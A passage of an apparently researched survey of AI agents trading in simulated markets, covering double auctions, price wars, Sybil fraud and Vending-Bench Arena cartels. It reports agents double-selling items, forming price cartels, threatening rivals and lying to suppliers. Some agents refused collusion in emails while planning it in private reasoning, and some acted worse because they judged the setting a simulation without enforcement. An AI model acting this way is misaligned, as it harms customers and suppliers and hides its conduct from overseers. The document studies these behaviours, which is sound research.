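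People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The price differences are transfers, like the $6 in the restaurant example. If the same buyer gets the bike either way, Opus earns its owner $27 more and the buyer pays $27 more. Additional deals, by contrast, can create new surplus, though an Opus agent may also have made deals that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. The trial is therefore good evidence that a stronger agent benefits its owner, but weaker evidence on whether stronger agents make the whole market better off.

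Anthropic also concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced. But among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, this is consistent with no preference or with a fairly strong preference for Opus. The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret, because someone who sees that a bike sold for $38 can't know that another agent would have got $65.

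Instructions mattered less than the choice of model. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on prices, once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions. The agents did follow other instructions closely. For example, one agent adopted the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck at an employee's request.

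The trial also shows how much Magentic Marketplace simplifies what customers want. Alice Babel's request lists everything that matters to her. The interviews in Project Deal took less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The snowboard suited his taste, but the agent had no information about what he owned. The formula in Magentic Marketplace could count a purchase like this as a perfect fit.

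Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers and colleagues, and strangers might have been less satisfied and would have had more reason to cheat. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

### After the payment

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are limited because neither the agents nor the market had to learn from past transactions. A restaurant that sells an unsuitable meal keeps its place in the search results, and a customer who overpays doesn't shop more carefully next time. Sellers also don't adjust their prices to how agents shop. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI shoppers should check whether buyers still gain after sellers make such adjustments. For example, if agents became worse at comparing offers as lists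 grew longer, sellers could raise prices without losing many customers.

Magentic Marketplace also stops at payment, whereas Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, track the goods after they are sold. They simulate a second-hand market in which 100 agents both buy and sell, and the software records each item's owner and condition. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copy the market, put a different model in charge of 20 of the agents, and run it for another week. This lets them test several models starting with the same stocks and trading histories.

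Accepting an offer doesn't reserve the item, so a seller has to remember what it has already promised. With ordinary instructions, all five tested models, including GPT-5.5, tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Every model did this more often when given sales targets and deadlines. Some of these cases may be bookkeeping errors rather than dishonesty, and a platform that reserved items automatically would prevent many of them.

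The researchers also told some agents to exploit other traders. Under these instructions, 33.4% of the agents' agreed sales went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised, up from 15.4%. For GPT-5.4, the share reached 55.5%. The platform recorded these sales as completed, so a count of completed deals would have included them as successes. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from items the sellers had never owned. Wang and colleagues ran each combination of model, market and instructions only once, so the figures for single models are uncertain.

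## Competing sellers, market efficiency and market collapse

Competition should get goods from the sellers who can supply them most cheaply to the buyers who value them most, and push prices towards cost, though a seller with overheads must charge more than its stock costs. LLM agents have failed at both in recent simulations. Some haggle so long that profitable trades never happen, and others end up in markets where most sellers go bankrupt.

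### The double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks. If the highest bid is $1.80 and the lowest ask is $2.20, a buyer can raise the bid to $1.90 and wait, or pay $2.20 and trade at once. Most of the world's centralised financial markets work this way.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers a private price limit each. A buyer's limit is the most they can pay, and a seller's limit is their cost. Both sets of limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The competitive equilibrium price is $2.00, where supply equals demand because six buyers and six sellers can trade without a loss. No trader knows enough to calculate this price.

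At $2.00, the six buyers gain 1.25 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0 = $3.75 and the six sellers gain the same, so the maximum surplus is $7.50. Efficiency is the share of this surplus that the traders achieve. If the buyer with the highest limit trades with the seller with the lowest limit, they gain $2.50 between them at any price, which is a third of the maximum. The number of trades is a poor measure of efficiency, because if every buyer traded with the seller whose limit matched their own, there would be 11 trades and an efficiency of zero.

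The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that when small groups of people trade in a double auction, prices quickly approach the equilibrium. In later experiments by Gode and Sunder, human traders achieved average efficiencies between 90.2% and 100% across five markets, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009). Programs that bid at random but never accepted a loss did about as well, so the auction's rules seem to account for much of this efficiency. *Time Matters* (2021) adds that random bidding isn't enough in asymmetric markets, for example when all sellers have the same cost.

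Theory also gives a reason to expect good results. Pennanen (2026), in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, proves that if the prices and allocations in a series of double auctions converge, they converge to a competitive equilibrium, possibly with transfers between traders. But the proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and LLM agents turned out to be slow.

Struski and colleagues ran five rounds with each of three models and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows averages for the first and last rounds. Price dispersion is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

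| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human subjects | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |

None of the three models fully converged to the equilibrium price. By the last round, the human subjects' prices were typically off by 7 cents, while those of GPT-5.4 mini, the best of the models, were off by 23 cents. GPT-5.4's efficiency fell to 36% in the fourth round. The comparison with Gode and Sunder's random traders is rough because they traded in different markets, but this market is symmetric and should have suited random bidding.

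The main problem was that agents usually improved on the best offer by a single cent. GPT-5.4 rarely accepted an offer until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Closing a gap of $1 in one-cent steps takes 100 moves, and a round lasted at most 300 turns, so agents had time for about three such trades. Gemini accepted gaps of around 50 cents on average and traded more.

Some of this slowness may come from the harness. The prompt stated that a cap on orders could end the round, but not how many turns were left, and waiting had no penalty until the round ended. An agent told only to maximise its profit therefore had little basis for deciding when to settle. Struski and colleagues concede that a longer round might produce more trades, but argue that speed matters in itself because a market is inefficient while it converges. A simple follow-up would be to show the agents how many turns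 remain.

GPT-5.4 mini also behaved differently as a seller than as a buyer. Over 90% of its sellers' price improvements were one cent, while nearly 40% of its buyers' were more than 25 cents. Since the market is symmetric for buyers and sellers, this difference must come from the model, and it probably explains why prices stayed above $2.00. In a real market, the buyers' principals would have paid those higher prices.

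The smaller GPT model produced the more efficient market, but the experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of size and included only one pair of models from the same family. An earlier replication, *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024), also found that LLM traders fell short of human ones. These failures make price-fixing harder to detect, because a price above the competitive level may only mean that the agents are bad at trading.

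### Undercutting and bankruptcy

Competition can also be too fierce. In Bertrand competition with identical goods, the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each seller therefore wants to undercut its rivals slightly, and the only equilibrium is a price at or just above marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, first tested ordinary learning algorithms in this game. After ten million periods, prices were close to cost in 20 of the 21 pairings without one unusual algorithm. LLM sellers were less predictable, and how far they undercut one another depended partly on the harness. When they read the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period, copies of the same model kept prices high. When they read a summary of their own profits and only occasionally updated a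 range of prices to draw from, prices moved towards cost.

The textbook game has no bankruptcy, so a price war can't force any seller out of the market. Agent Bazaar, a simulation framework from 2026, adds bankruptcy in a scenario called The Crash. Five firms sell one good to 50 consumers for 365 days. Each firm starts with $500, pays $1 for each unit it buys and $2 a day in overheads, and decides every day how much to stock and what to charge.

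Ignoring tax, a firm that sells *q* units a day breaks even at a price of 1 + 2/*q* dollars. If five firms share 30 sales equally, each needs $1.33. If one firm makes all 30 sales, it needs only $1.07, so it can undercut the others without losing money. Firms can lose more money in a price war when the simulation is longer. A firm with no sales runs out of cash after 250 days, but in a 100-day run it would finish with $300 and count as a survivor.

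The designers varied how many firms' prices each consumer could see. They also gave some firms, called "stabilizing firms", a harness whose prompt instructs them never to sell below cost, to hold their prices when competitors cut theirs, and to buy only the stock they expect to sell. The table shows how many firms went bankrupt under some of these conditions.

| Firms each consumer sees | Stabilizing firms | Firms that went bankrupt |
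|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | Gemini 3 Flash 20%, GPT-5.4 13%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 13% |
| 3 | None | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0% |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 over 80% |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | Gemini 3 Flash 7% |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | All three over 65% |

Each condition had three runs, or 15 firms, so 20% is three firms and 7% is one. The large differences are still hard to dismiss. All of Sonnet's firms survived without help, while most of Gemini's and GPT's failed in the same market even with three stabilizing firms.

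Showing consumers more prices made the collapse worse, although better information for buyers normally counts as an improvement. Price cuts brought larger rewards because more customers noticed them. Once its rivals had gone bankrupt, the remaining firm could charge what it liked. Without stabilizing firms, Gemini's average price ended at 3.42 times unit cost and GPT's at 3.69 times. A measure of consumer welfare taken during the price war would not have included the effect of these later high prices.

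The stabilizing prompt combines advice about prices with advice about stock, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Stock may matter a good deal, since firms can also fail by buying goods that nobody wants. Stability also costs consumers money. Prices in the stable markets were between 1.45 and 2.69 times unit cost, and several were well above the $1.33 at which a firm with six sales a day breaks even. The prompt tells every seller not to follow a price cut, as a price-fixing ring would, though the purpose here is to keep the firms in business.

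### One seller behind many listings

Agent Bazaar's second scenario, The Lemon Market, is named after the economist George Akerlof's work on used-car markets, where sellers know more about the cars than buyers do. Twelve sellers list cars for twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest actor poses as three, six or nine of the sellers (a Sybil attack) and advertises poor cars as good ones. A buyer sees up to five listings per round, bids on one or passes, and rates the seller after a purchase.

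With three false sellers, fraudulent listings received less than 5% of revenue, whichever model controlled the buyers. With nine, they received 10% to 17%, even though three-quarters of the sellers were false, so buyers evidently avoided most of the bad listings. However, bids fell from about ten per round to six. The designers attribute this to buyers declining to bid on suspicious cars, but the number of honest sellers had also fallen from nine to three, so there were fewer good cars to bid on.

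The ratings contained useful information, but the buyers didn't use it consistently. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while the false sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. New sellers start at 0.8, so the attacker can get a better reputation by abandoning a damaged identity and opening a new one.

A second harness, the "Skeptical Guardian", warns buyers that some sellers lie and tells them to weigh each description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. With six false sellers and Gemini buyers, it cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30% and brought the buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. But the prompt also lists typical prices for each quality of car, such as $2,500 to $9,000 for a poor one, so some of the improvement may come from this price guide rather than from greater suspicion. A real marketplace could publish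 such a guide for cars, though this would be harder for unusual goods.

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to make false identities less useful by rating sellers from payment records. They used 66 million payments by AI agents on 16 blockchains, worth $6.1 million in total and averaging about 9 cents each. A seller's rating depends on chains of payments that connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts. One version uses maximum flow, the most that can pass through a network given the capacity of each link. If only $10 of payments connect the trusted network to a fraudster's identities, those identities can't get more than $10 of flow from outside, even if they pay one another a million dollars.

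In tests covering 813 buyers, simulated attackers had to spend an amount equal to 20% of the buyers' total spending to manipulate the ratings. Ramji and colleagues estimate that this makes manipulation about 23 times harder than in a standard system that relies on similarity between buyers. The method is weaker in markets like that for used cars, because a cheated buyer has also paid. It should work better for cheap services that satisfied customers buy repeatedly.

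Another approach is to give the sellers better goals. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated 600 one-off markets in which an expert seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs. The sellers had one of four instructions: no stated objective, self-interest, dislike of inequality, or concern for efficiency. Under one set of market rules, customers could expect to lose money whichever instruction the sellers had. The sellers who cared about efficiency also priced the more expensive treatment below its cost, so an honest seller would have lost money.

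### The Economic Alignment Score

Agent Bazaar combines its results in an Economic Alignment Score with four parts: stability, integrity, welfare and profitability. Each part is a model's result divided by the best result any model achieved. The table shows some of the scores for 20 models.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained in Agent Bazaar | 0.79 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 |
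| Mistral 7B | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, untrained | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.18 |

The designers conclude that economic alignment is distinct from general capability. Model size is a poor predictor of economic alignment, since two Hermes models of equal size are at opposite ends of the table. But size isn't the same as capability, and comparing the results with scores on other benchmarks would provide better evidence.

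It is also hard to tell from a single number why a model did well or badly. Sonnet 4.6 had no bankruptcies in the three-firm condition without help, but as a buyer it let through more fraudulent sales than Gemini did. Averaging these results would be of little use to someone choosing an agent either to set prices or to buy cars, because each task depends on a different one.

Another problem with dividing by the best result is that a new model can change the scores of the old ones. Suppose the score were a simple average of stability and profitability. Model A has a stability of 0.9 and earns $10, while model B has 0.6 and earns $20. A then scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and B scores (0.67 + 1)/2 = 0.83. If a third model with very low stability earns $40, A's score falls to 0.63 and B's to 0.58. A is now ahead, although neither model has changed its behaviour. The designers accept these shifts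 because they want to measure performance relative to a population, but a score of 0.79 can then be interpreted only by knowing which other models were tested.

The top model is a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen that the designers trained by reinforcement learning in both scenarios. In The Crash, they began with markets where all five firms were stabilizing and added competitive firms as survival improved. In The Lemon Market, they raised the number of false sellers from three to about seven. The buyer's reward there gave a weight of 0.4 to detecting false sellers and 0.3 each to the buyer's surplus and the health of the market.

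Training helped a lot in The Crash. The stability score rose from 0.39 to 0.62 with the mixed markets, and the price settled near $2.00, twice the unit cost. Competitive firms that shared a market with the trained ones survived 68% of the time, up from 0%. Training helped much less in The Lemon Market. The buyer detected 92% of false sellers after training, up from 88%, and it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time.

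The comparison with other models almost certainly makes the trained model look better than it is. It had practised in the two environments that determine the score, for a reward that overlaps with what the score measures, while the other models had only a prompt. If it also set the best result in any part, including it lowered the other models' scores. The survival of the competitive firms is harder to dismiss, because they weren't being trained. But those firms were frozen copies of the original Qwen model, and the designers acknowledge that they haven't tested rivals that keep adapting. A fairer test would put the trained model in an unfamiliar market, with different costs and several goods, against firms that learn to exploit a rival whose price never changes.

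### Twenty retailers in Market-Bench

Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Bench*, put 20 models from 2025 or earlier into one market as competing retailers. Each starts with 22,500 in simulated money. The market runs for six time steps, and each step has two stages:

1. The retailers bid for a supplier's stock of eight items. The highest bidders get the goods and pay what they bid.
2. They set retail prices and write a slogan. Software compares the slogans with hidden descriptions of the buyers, such as thrifty or ethical, to decide which shops each buyer is likely to notice. The buyer then chooses the cheapest of those shops that has the item.

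The simulation rejects a retailer's whole set of bids if the total exceeds its funds. In an example from the appendix, Gemini 2.5 Pro bids 22,545 with 22,500 to spend. Retailers have a chance to correct such errors in a second round of bidding. The table shows results for some of the models, averaged over ten runs. The fill rate is the share of attempted purchases that a retailer could supply.

| Model | Total profit | Profit margin | Fill rate |
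|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36,589 | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26,104 | 19.0% | 19.4% |
| o3 | 13,368 | 9.7% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10,619 | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7,619 | 11.7% | 7.9% |
| Phi-4 | 7,565 | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | −58 | −0.4% | 1.5% |

The two Gemini models earned just over half of all the profit. o3 supplied a larger share of its customers than any other model but made less on each sale. Qwen3 earned nothing because it never submitted a valid bid, a formatting failure that is little evidence of its business sense. How well a retailer's slogan matched buyers' descriptions correlated only weakly with profit (0.16), and the retailers soon wrote similar slogans.

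Zheng and colleagues report that the Gini coefficient for wealth rose from 0.07 to 0.21. This looks modest partly because every retailer's wealth includes the same starting funds. The Gini coefficient for the 20 average profits alone is about 0.68.

A retailer goes bankrupt if its funds fall below zero, but this rule seems to have had little effect. Retailers can't overspend on stock, so only storage costs could push them below zero, and even the worst model lost an average of only 58. Yet the share of active retailers fell to around 40%. Most inactive retailers had probably kept their money but failed to win stock. Zheng and colleagues suggest that early failures left retailers short of revenue for later bids. That can't be the whole explanation, because a retailer that bought nothing in the first step could bid as much in the second, though richer rivals could now outbid it. The simulation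 also ran for only six steps, which makes it hard to tell whether the inactive retailers would have recovered.

Market-Bench measures which retailers do well. It doesn't report what buyers gained or how close the market came to the largest possible surplus, so its results are less useful for judging whether the retailers' competition benefits anyone else.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), a different benchmark with almost the same name, tests how well models predict their own performance. Six models predicted whether they could complete each of 93 programming tasks and how many tokens they would need. A market for AI labour depends on such predictions, because an agent that misjudges its own ability will bid too high or too low for the work.

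The researchers turned each prediction into a bid. With a $2 penalty for failure, a model that expects to succeed with probability *p* breaks even at

bid = (token cost + 2(1 − *p*)) / *p*.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both completed 80.6% of the tasks, but Gemini was overconfident, with an average prediction of 92.9%, and GPT-5.2 was underconfident, with an average of 63.2%. Leaving out the token cost, these averages give bids of $0.15 and $1.16. A bid won if it was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1, so Gemini won 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 5%. Telling the models how they had done on other tasks made their predictions more accurate but barely changed their average profit.

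## Price agreements between rival agents

Sellers can escape a price war by agreeing not to undercut one another, but their customers can lose more than the sellers gain.

### What a cartel costs buyers

A cartel is a group of competing sellers who agree on prices or divide a market. Suppose buyers purchase *Q* = 120 − 40*P* units a day at a price of *P* dollars, and each unit costs $1 to supply. Nobody buys at $3 or more. The buyers' surplus is the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price, *Q*(3 − *P*)/2, and the sellers' profit is *Q*(*P* − 1).

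| Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| $2.00 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| $2.50 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

When the price rises from $1 to $2, buyers lose $60 and sellers gain $40. The other $20 disappears because buyers no longer purchase 40 of the units. They valued those units at $1.50 on average, so each lost sale wastes an average of 50 cents. A well-run cartel would stop at $2, since a higher price would reduce the sellers' profit.

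If two sellers share the market equally, each seller's profit rises from 0 to 20. A test that scores only the sellers would record a large Pareto improvement. Including the buyers corrects this under utilitarian welfare, which falls from 80 to 60, but not under Nash welfare, which rises from 80 × 0 × 0 = 0 to 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 when the buyers are counted as one player. Nash welfare is therefore a poor guide when perfect competition leaves sellers with no profit.

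Sellers with overheads need a price above $1. If three sellers each pay $2 a day in overheads, a price of about $1.08 covers them. Avoiding the bankruptcies described in the previous section would therefore justify only a small part of the rise to $2.

### Vending-Bench Arena

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives models a simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. A model starts with $500, looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

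Vending-Bench Arena adds rivals to the solo version. Several agents run their own machines at the same location and compete for the same customers, who almost always pick the cheapest option. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. Each agent's score is its own bank balance at the end of the year, and the agents are told in the prompt that nothing else counts.

An agreement to keep prices high is therefore a social dilemma for the sellers. Suppose three machines evenly split sales of 30 bottles of water a day, at a profit of 65 cents a bottle. An agent that sticks to the agreed price earns $6.50 a day. If it cuts its price by one cent and takes all the customers, it earns $19.20. The temptation to undercut should be greatest at the end of the year, because unsold stock adds nothing to the score and rivals have no time left to retaliate.

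### Arena results in 2026

Early in the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and told one rival that it was already coordinating with GPT-5.2. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals that badly needed stock. The rise in the water price suggests that the agreement had an effect for at least a while. But these episodes come from very long records, so they are poor evidence of how often the model colluded.

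Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 colluded less often than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. In one case, it accepted a proposal to coordinate prices, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that the collusion had held perfectly. If a drink costs $1.50 wholesale and sells for $2, a 34% increase raises the profit on it from 50 cents to $1.18, so the seller earns more even if it loses half its sales. The claim that the agreement held is the agent's own, and a record of every seller's prices would be better evidence.

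Opus 4.8 also threatened sellers who cut their prices. It told one of them that it and another seller had much deeper reserves, so the price-cutter would run out of money first in a price war. GPT-4's players in Welfare Diplomacy lacked this willingness to punish, which left their peace open to attack. In a cartel, such threats protect high prices, so a test that rewards agents for punishing defectors may also reward a skill that makes them better at price-fixing.

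The next model, Claude Fable 5, played five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose a price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make one competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Fable 5 proposed cartels but still finished behind both rivals. A seller that refuses to join a cartel can profit from it by undercutting the members while still charging a high price. GPT-5.5 may have benefited this way, although better purchasing could equally explain its results.

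Andon Labs also ran internal business simulations separate from the Arena, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still arise about 10% of the time. The runs are therefore some evidence, though not conclusive, that Fable 5 is the more collusive model.

In July, Claude Opus 5 played six games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It proposed or joined a cartel in all six. According to Inc. Russia, however, Sol made the first proposal, which was that nobody should sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. The wholesale price was $1.50. Once its rivals had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it matched Sol's price. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking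 the agreement.

Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Comparing how often the models broke their agreements would also require knowing how many each made. At least some of Opus 5's breaches were deliberate, since it planned to undercut its rivals on the most profitable products while still negotiating with them. It also offered other sellers wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

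Buyers could pay almost the full cartel price even in a market where every agreement fails. When Sol and Opus 5 both charged $2.14, customers paid one cent less than the agreed price. If sellers kept cutting by a cent a day, they would need about two months to reach the wholesale price. A count of breaches therefore measures how far the sellers can trust one another rather than how much buyers pay.

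The result was very different in the newest round, where none of the models colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four games between those three models. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

With no cartels in only four games, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends up to 60%. But the contrast with Opus 5's games is unlikely to be luck. If all ten games had been equally prone to collusion, there would have been a 1 in 210 chance of all six games with cartels falling in Opus 5's round. The rivals also differed between rounds, so this compares two groups of models. The thirty rejections are better evidence about Opus 5.5 itself.

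All three models avoided cartels but still deceived suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices that were each about a fifth lower than what it had actually paid. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds to customers, and Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests, so buyers lost money without any agreement between sellers.

### Bank balances as a measure of collusion

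The table compares each model's average balance in the solo version with its average in the Arena. The Arena figures for the first two models are approximate and come from TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator.

| Model | Solo | Arena | Difference | Cartels in its Arena round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% | Yes |
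| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% | No |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% | No |

Andon Labs' leaderboard lists the $11,182 for Opus 5 as a solo result, not an Arena score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) incorrectly presents it as the result of competition.

Every model earned less when it had competitors, and Opus 5's earnings fell by the largest share even though it joined a cartel in every game. Kimi K3 finished with about $3,200, which brought the total for the three models in the July round to roughly $17,600, compared with $26,554 for the three that didn't collude. This doesn't show that cartels are unprofitable, because the later models may have been better at buying stock, and the models in the July round kept breaking their agreements. But the balances alone aren't enough to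 identify which round had the cartels.

The balances also don't measure the effect on customers. To apply the calculation at the start of this section, researchers would need the prices that customers paid, the wholesale costs and an estimate of how many sales the higher prices prevented. They could then distinguish between a cartel that raised the price of water for a year and one that collapsed the next morning, both of which currently count as collusion.

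### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also keep prices high without agreeing to anything. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* recounts an episode in which Fable 5 refused in writing to fix prices with a rival. In its private reasoning, it planned to match its competitors' higher prices because this would probably earn everyone the most. Someone searching only the agents' emails would count this as a refusal.

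Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied tacit price coordination in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had language models set prices for competing firms that couldn't communicate, and gave them no instruction to collude. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes in the prompt's wording substantially affected how high the prices went. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

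These models are now old, but the finding still matters for experimental design. If sellers can reach high prices without communicating, a high price in the Arena doesn't prove that email caused it. The Arena always allows email, so it has no comparison group without it.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) compared auctions in which sellers could exchange messages with auctions in which they could not, and found that communication increased collusion. Collusion also varied with the model and with pressure such as oversight or urgent demands from an authority figure. The auctions without messages are a useful baseline because LLM traders can miss the competitive price simply by trading badly. If sellers charge more when they can communicate, bad trading alone is less likely to explain the higher prices.

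Sellers can also divide a market, so that each has part of it to itself. Opus 5 tried this in the Arena by assigning product categories to different machines. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to supply and the market determines the price. Their agents came to dominate particular goods without being told to collude.

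Firms can earn more by dividing markets than by competing in them. Suppose two firms can each supply two goods, and each good has the demand curve from the start of the section and a unit cost of $1. If the firms compete in both markets, each supplies 26.7 units of each good at $1.67 and earns $17.8 per good, or $35.6 in total. If each firm instead takes one good for itself and supplies 40 units at $2, it earns $40, and the buyers' surplus across both goods falls from $71 to $40.

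Either firm could break this arrangement by supplying 20 units of the other firm's good, which would push the price down to $1.50 and earn it an extra $10. A firm that stays out gives up this profit, perhaps because it expects the other to retaliate by entering its market. But the firms might divide the market in the same way under ordinary competition if each could produce one of the goods much more cheaply. The best sign of collusion is therefore a firm that avoids a market it could profitably enter.

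### Prompts, memory and awareness of the simulation

The agents in the Arena are instructed only to maximise profit, and in some runs they were told to do whatever it took. It is fair to object that an agent that fixes prices under these instructions is only doing its job, and that a real company would also tell it to obey the law. The instructions may encourage collusion, but they don't make it inevitable, since GPT-5.5 had the same goal as Fable 5 in the same games and never accepted a price agreement.

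Models that write more messages have more opportunities to collude. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Andon Labs found that this didn't fully explain the difference in collusion, because the share of Fable 5's emails that were about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's. For example, if Opus 4.8 sent 100 emails and 5 were about coordinating prices, Fable 5 would send about 600, with more than 60 about coordinating prices.

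The rate of collusion per email better measures a model's inclination to collude when it talks to a rival. Customers are affected by the total amount of collusion, so a model that sends many emails could harm them more than one that sends few, even if it rarely colludes in any given email.

Memory may also affect the results. When an agent's record grows too long for the model to read, the harness condenses it, and details can be lost. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at the "Max" effort setting as at "High", so the harness condensed its record more than twice as often. An agent that undercuts an agreed price might have forgotten the agreement. Forgetting could also explain why Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal and then pursued it later in the same run, though it often excused its behaviour, for example by calling a cartel "market stabilization".

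Andon Labs counts a model's false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Researchers could apply the same rule to broken agreements and count a betrayal only if the agreement was still in the model's context when the model broke it.

The hardest objection to answer is that the agents were aware of the simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. Opus 4.8 went ahead with a price agreement after concluding that the simulation allowed it. Both might behave better if they thought real people would pay the higher prices. On another occasion, though, Opus 4.8 declined to collude because collusion was probably against the rules, and it also wondered what punishments the designers might have programmed. An agent like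 that could behave worse in a real market where it sees no sign of enforcement.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that the artificial setting isn't a good enough reason to dismiss the results. He says people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do. This is a reasonable argument for taking the results seriously, but it doesn't help estimate how often the same models would fix prices in practice. Researchers could learn more by running the same market twice, once with obvious signs of a simulation and once with realistic records and customers, and comparing the prices.

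### Enforcement against cartels

The agents in the Arena could report one another to management, but in the July round management accepted the complaints and never acted on them. The main threat to a cartel was therefore its own members undercutting the agreed price. A reporting system could even help a cartel. Sol, for example, wanted management to punish Opus 5 for charging less than the agreed price. If management had agreed, it would have been enforcing the cartel, and customers would have paid more.

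Real competition authorities would treat such a complaint as evidence against both sellers. Many also offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that reports it, so each member has reason to fear that another will report first. An Arena with a similar rule could test whether agents still make agreements when any partner might report them.

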